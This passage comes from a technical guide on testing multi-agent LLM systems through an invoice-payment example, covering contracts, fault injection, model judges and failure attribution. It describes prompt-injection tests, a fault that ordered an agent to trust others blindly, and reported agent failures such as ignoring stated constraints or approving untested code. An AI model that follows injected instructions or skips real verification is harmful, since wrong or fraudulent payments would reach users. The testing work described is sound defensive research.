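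The outcome labels in HTN-Orchestrate (Deng et al.) are a partial version of this. An orchestrator that reaches its time limit also returns a list of gaps, but the next agent can't tell from the label "unresolved" whether to search again or request access.

A reply of "not permitted" can itself reveal something confidential, for example that the company has a restricted file on a supplier. If that matters, the component that combines the results can receive a neutral "ask the clerk", while the reason goes only to someone allowed to see it. This is safer than replying "not found", which gives the component false information.

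### Which remedies have been tested

The evidence for these remedies is uneven, and much of it comes from tests of something slightly different.

| Remedy | Closest test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Fixed fields kept hidden instructions out of three agents | Whether they preserve constraints or improve joins |
| Repeated constraints | Agents broke rules in their own instructions in 0.9 to 10.1% of turns | Whether repetition helps at a merge |
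| "Not permitted" and "not found" | Deng and colleagues use outcome labels, but ran no version without them | Whether mergers respond correctly to each status |
| Provenance | Deng and colleagues attach evidence references, also without a comparison | Whether mergers settle conflicts better with it |
| Access to raw evidence | Retrieval cut failures from 74.6 to 36.4% in debates | Whether it helps a merger in a divided task |

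Required fields, statuses and version numbers need little experimental support when an ordinary program enforces them. A program that refuses any payment without a hold status will do so every time, and developers can test that it does. Experimental evidence is needed when a model reads the fields and decides what to do, because a merger can ignore a status just as one ignored a "Critical Security Constraint".

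A program can check only the fields that someone thought to include, so developers will also want the merger to detect problems they didn't foresee. Giving the merger the raw evidence is the best-tested remedy, but it weakens the separation of permissions more than any other remedy because it puts the text of the emails in the merger's context. A second reader avoids this, but someone still has to know which fact to check.

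One possible compromise is for the reader to pass its results to the checker, as in the fixed pipeline. The checker could then report that two invoices share an order, or that an account has changed, without waiting for the merger to find it. Because the checker would receive values from strangers' emails, the reader would have to return only fixed fields.

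## How the combined result is tested

The company can test each component of its invoice system separately, giving the reader emails with known amounts, the checker orders with known totals, and the merger a small batch in which every order has one invoice. All three may pass, but when invoices 31 and 32 arrive the next morning, the merger lists the total of their shared order twice. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, so checks on components can't replace a check on the whole system. Approving each subtask separately can also miss harm that the subtasks cause only in combination.

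A correct final result doesn't show that the process was sound either. A merger that ignores supplier holds still produces a correct list on a day when no supplier is on hold. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) reports another example, in which GPT-5-mini ran in smolagents, a framework that forces a tool call at every step. The model misinterpreted an error message saying that it had used up its questions to the user, and repeated the same call up to 23 times. It could still reach its goal, and a test that checked only the outcome would have counted those runs as successes, but it often used at least ten times as many tokens as other models.

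### Checks on returns, contracts and final checks

The easiest tests to run check each sub-agent's result as it arrives. A program can check that the reader's list has 40 entries, that every amount is a number and that every order number exists. Such checks can catch many errors. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the failures of one multi-agent system, AgentVerse, running on a 14-billion-parameter model, and found that output in the wrong format caused 53 per cent of them on one question set and 57 per cent on another.

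A contract goes further and states what a component assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. For the invoices, the contracts might be:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | It can open every email in the mailbox | One entry per invoice, with the amount as written |
| Order checker | It can read six fields of every open order | One entry per open order, with a status if it couldn't read the record |
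| Merger | It has an entry for every invoice and every open order, and an order may have several invoices | One row per invoice, and no order paid beyond its total |
| Payment drafter | Every row marked "pay" has passed the merger's checks | One draft for each of those rows and no others |

The useful test is to compare the contracts at each arrow in the graph. The reader's and checker's guarantees must together cover everything the merger assumes. If the checker guarantees an entry only for "every order it can see", but the merger assumes an entry for every open order, both can meet their contracts while the company loses track of invoice 12.

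Developers usually have to write these contracts from scratch. *FLARE* (2026), which describes a testing tool for multi-agent systems, points out that agents' intended behaviour is scattered across prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files, with no single specification that a program could read.

An executable check on the final result is a program that tests the drafts against the company's rules. It repeats the merger's checks on totals, accounts and holds, using facts taken directly from the order database, and confirms that all 40 invoices have an outcome.

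The final check has to test whether the combined result does what the user wanted, and it is easy to substitute a more convenient test. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess program that a team of agents wrote and reviewed. The reviewers approved it because it compiled, but no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. Adding a step that checked the overall objective improved the same system's task success by 15.6 per cent.

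### Model judges

Some qualities of a result are hard to test with a program, such as whether the clerk's note on invoice 17 clearly explains why the payment needs attention. Developers often have a model judge such text, so they need to know how well its judgments match people's.

Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

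where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 label failures in records of agents' work. With a few examples to follow, it agreed with human experts 94 per cent of the time, but *κ* was only 0.77. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 74 per cent, presumably because most kinds of failure are absent from most runs. The judge found 77 per cent of the failures that the experts had found. Without the examples it found 62 per cent, and *κ* fell to 0.58. The experts themselves reached 0.88 after several rounds of refining the definitions together.

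Other judges have done somewhat better on narrower jobs. Pitre and colleagues tested their automatic labels for failed debates against settled human labels and report F1 scores, which penalise both missed failures and false reports, of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. *POIROT* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that strong judges agree with people more than 80 per cent of the time on open-ended tasks, about as often as people agree with each other. It adds that each judge takes a lot of work to build because it needs expert knowledge of the system's subject.

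For the invoices, a judge that misses a quarter of failures would be a poor substitute for adding up the payments, but it would be a reasonable way to review the clerk's notes. If the judge reads the emails for that review, it can also be exposed to a hidden instruction, so it should have no tools and its approval shouldn't release anything.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, a tester deliberately introduces a known fault at a chosen point and watches what happens downstream. Testers can use it to study rare failures, because waiting for these to happen by themselves is slow and can be dangerous. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes causing failures deliberately as a standard way to evaluate systems that must be dependable.

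In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems, each running on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. They did this by altering prompts (for example, to give an agent two conflicting roles), intercepting and rewriting an agent's output (for example, to remove a constraint or change an argument in a tool call), and rerouting messages (in circles, repeatedly or to the wrong agents).

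Four scores describe the result:

- Robustness: the share of tasks completed with the fault, among those the system had completed without it.
- Occurrence: the share of runs in which the system noticed something and responded.
- Local success: the share of those responses that repaired the fault.
- Final success: the share of runs with a response in which the whole task succeeded.

Rates of repair and final success can differ a good deal. When the fault was in a tool call, the systems repaired it every time they responded, but final success was as low as about 61 per cent in some cases. The repair may come after other agents have already used the bad value.

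Robustness scores differ widely for two of the systems, MetaGPT and Table-Critic. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of stages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents can send work back for correction. The score ranges cover the two models.

| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | Above 89% |
| An agent with conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
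| An order to trust other agents completely | 0% | 6–71% |

For the last row, Jia and colleagues told the reviewing agent to accept everything it received. GPT-5 followed the instruction and scored 6 per cent, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3 often didn't follow it, caught the errors and scored 71 per cent. This is one fault in one system, so it's weak evidence that stronger models are less robust in general. But it's a good reason not to tell the invoice merger that the reader's values are always correct.

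Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's loop of review and correction for much of its advantage. But the two systems did different tasks, so the comparison can't show whether the architecture or the task made the difference. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* offers some independent support, across four tasks and six systems. Faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5 per cent in a hierarchical structure, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in two others, and reviewing agents corrected up to 96.4 per cent of the errors.

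The robustness score also lacks a control, because Jia and colleagues ran each task only once without a fault. A system that succeeded partly by luck might fail a second run even with no fault. This matters most for Camel, their third system, which completed only 33 to 38 per cent of its tasks to begin with. Repeating the fault-free runs would show how much of the loss the fault caused. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) makes this easier by keeping matching records of runs with and without a fault, although testers still have to compare them by hand.

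### Tracing a failure to its source

When a test fails, the developer has to find out what went wrong and where. To help identify what went wrong, Cemri and colleagues developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure, from about 150 records of agents' work. They then had the model judge apply it to 1,642 records from seven frameworks.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
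| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%) |
| Verification | 24% | Wrong verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%) |

Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3 per cent of the failures Cemri and colleagues counted. This doesn't show that a merger rarely loses anything, because MAST came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026). Three of MAST's failure types, including repeated steps, don't arise when every agent has its own context, and they account for about a fifth of the failures counted. The invoice system would probably have a different mix of failures.

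Finding where a failure began is harder. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a step that, if someone had corrected it, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they take the earliest:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which correcting step *t* makes the task succeed

The Who&When dataset has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours annotating the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels.

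Using GPT-4o, the best method for finding the agent named the right one 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best method for finding the step named the right one 14.2 per cent of the time. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have scored about 21 and 12 per cent, so the model helped to find the agent but barely helped to find the step. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for agents, while going through it step by step worked best for steps. Step accuracy fell to nearly zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

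Results have improved since. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared recent methods on two parts of Who&When, one with logs from automatically generated teams and the other with much longer logs from a single hand-built system. The table shows how often each method identified the right step.

| Method | Generated teams | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4% | 5.8% |
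| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log at once | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes from the log | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

ReCast runs the log through an open model and uses a small trained network to rank the steps from that model's internal activations, rather than asking a model for its judgement. Jin and colleagues trained the network on about 2,500 successful and failed runs from other sources. When they trained it on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, and tested it on the rest, it found the right step 91.4 per cent of the time. Random choice scores 25.7 per cent there, so the benchmark is easier, but the gap also suggests that a company would get much better results by training on labelled failures from its own system.

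*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports slightly higher figures for its best method, 72.3 per cent for agents and 50.0 per cent for steps. Jin and colleagues didn't include that method in their comparison, so it's unclear which method is better.

These scores need their own baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that on one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 96 per cent of the time. The scores also depend on whether a method is graded on finding the right step or the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent, because one agent may act many times.

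Fault injection avoids most of the labelling work, because the tester knows where the fault began. *Aegis* used automatically generated errors to build a collection of 9,533 runs with the faulty agents marked. Estimates like REPA's can also suggest which agent to inspect first. Finding the faulty agent is easier in the invoice system than in any of these benchmarks, because returns have fixed fields. If the right answers for a test batch are known, an ordinary program can check the returns in order and report the first wrong value.

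### Testing the system as well as the model

Benchmarks usually report how well a model does without measuring the effect of the software around it. Emde and colleagues built MASEval to measure that effect. They ran three models in three frameworks on three benchmarks, with two subjects from each benchmark. They kept the tools, the arrangement of agents, the simulated users and the step limits the same, but left each framework's default prompts, error handling and ways of presenting tools in place.

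Changing the model moved the score by an average of 14.2 percentage points from worst to best, and changing the framework moved it by 12.4. On one set of travel tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 in smolagents and 59.5 in LlamaIndex. All three models were inexpensive and similar in ability, so the result doesn't show that the choice of framework matters as much as the choice between a weak model and a strong one. Random variation also inflates both averages, because the best and worst of three noisy scores will differ even when the underlying performance is the same.

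MASEval measures resistance to attack separately from task success. A company that tested only task success could choose a framework that is easier to attack. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, LangGraph scored higher than LlamaIndex on the travel tasks (85.8 against 74.7), but in a different travel-themed test it resisted only 60.0 per cent of attacks, while LlamaIndex resisted 93.8 per cent.

### What to compare the system with

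The invoice system's score means little without two comparisons. One is with a single agent that has the same model, tools and token budget, since extra tokens alone can give a team an advantage. The other is with the same team without permission limits, where each sub-agent keeps its assigned task but can use every tool and record.

Suppose the single agent gets 92 per cent of batches right, the unrestricted team 88 and the restricted team 85. Dividing the work then lowers accuracy by four percentage points, and restricting access lowers it by another three. If an attack leads to a fraudulent draft in 20 per cent of runs with the single agent, 18 per cent with the unrestricted team and 1 per cent with the restricted team, nearly all the protection comes from the restrictions. Comparing only the single agent with the restricted team would not separate the effects of dividing the work from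 those of restricting access. All three systems should run on the same batches, so that none gets easier invoices than the others.

A permission design needs at least six scores:

| Score | How to measure it for the invoices |
|---|---|
| Task success | Share of batches in which all 40 invoices have the right outcome |
| Harm prevented | Money in wrong or fraudulent drafts, compared with the unrestricted team |
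| False denials | Share of legitimate calls that the software refuses |
| Delay | Extra time until the drafts are ready, including time spent waiting for the clerk |
| User burden | Questions to the clerk per batch, and minutes spent answering them |
| Audit quality | How often someone with only the logs can find the component that caused a planted fault |

Combining these into one number, as ClawArena-Team does with completion and permission management, could let a good average hide a design that stops every fraud by sending all 40 invoices to the clerk. User burden should be reported separately because requests for human review are already frequent. *MAESTRO* (2026) cites a finding that almost half of multi-agent applications run fewer than five steps before asking a person to evaluate the work.

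### A test plan for the invoice agent

The tester needs copies of the mailbox and order records, a simulated payment system, and a list of the correct outcomes for all 40 invoices. The tester changes one thing in each test and also repeats the batch unchanged as a control.

| Change | Right response | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Add "HOLD-7Q4: do not pay before 15 October" to one entry in the checker's return | The merged row keeps the code and no draft appears | The merger drops the restriction, or copies it and lists the payment anyway |
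| Change invoice 5 from €1,250 to €1,520 in the reader's return, then to €1,205 | The first goes to the clerk, and the tester records whether anything catches the second | The wrong amount reaches a draft |
| Deny the checker access to the order for invoice 12 | "Not permitted", and the invoice goes to the clerk | "Not found", and the merger rejects the invoice |
| Remove one permission | The system works as before or reports what it lacks | A complete-looking list with a wrong entry |

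A program can search for the marked restriction at every stage, as with the planted identifiers in AgentCollabBench, and the tester should check the drafts as well. Corrupting the account number, the order number and the checker's totals in turn is also useful, because each passes through different checks. To simulate attacks, the tester can pair ordinary invoices with hostile emails, as AgentDojo pairs tasks with injections.

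The last test removes each permission in turn to see whether the system needs it. There are eight to remove, because the reader can read the mailbox, the checker can read six fields and the drafter can create drafts. If the results get worse without a permission, the system needs it. If nothing changes, the permission may be unnecessary, or the batch may not have included a case that needed it. For example, removing access to the hold status changes nothing on a morning when no supplier is on hold. The batches must therefore include the rare cases, and a developer should be able to explain why a permission is unnecessary before removing it for good.

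Two permissions can also substitute for each other. Suppose the checker can find holds in both the order database and a nightly export. Removing access to just one of them doesn't change the result, so a tester who restored each permission before removing the next would conclude that both were unnecessary. It's safer to leave out a permission that seems unneeded while testing the others. The order of removal then determines which of the two remains, so the tester should try removing the more dangerous one first.

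### How many runs are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* in each run, it gets through *n* independent runs without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. For 300 runs,

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For *n* runs without a failure, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. Thirty such runs give a bound of almost 10 per cent, and a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Even at a failure rate of 1 per cent, a company that pays a batch of invoices on 250 days a year would expect two or three bad batches a year.

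The runs have to be independent and resemble real use. Forty invoices in one batch count as one run, because they share a brief and a merger. Running each of ten batches 30 times gives fewer than 300 independent tests of how the system handles new batches. If a batch's contents mostly determine whether it fails, the relevant number is ten, and the bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent.

The rule doesn't apply to adversarial cases because an attacker doesn't choose emails at random. Suppose only one wording in 1,000 gets past the defences. A test with 300 random wordings would probably find nothing, but an attacker who can try 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works, and can then send it every day. Perfect results against a fixed set of attacks show only that those attacks failed. The company should also hire testers who know the design and can adapt to each refusal, and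 it should record how many attempts they make. To prevent the most serious losses, it should rely on checks that don't depend on how an email is worded, such as taking every account number from the order records.
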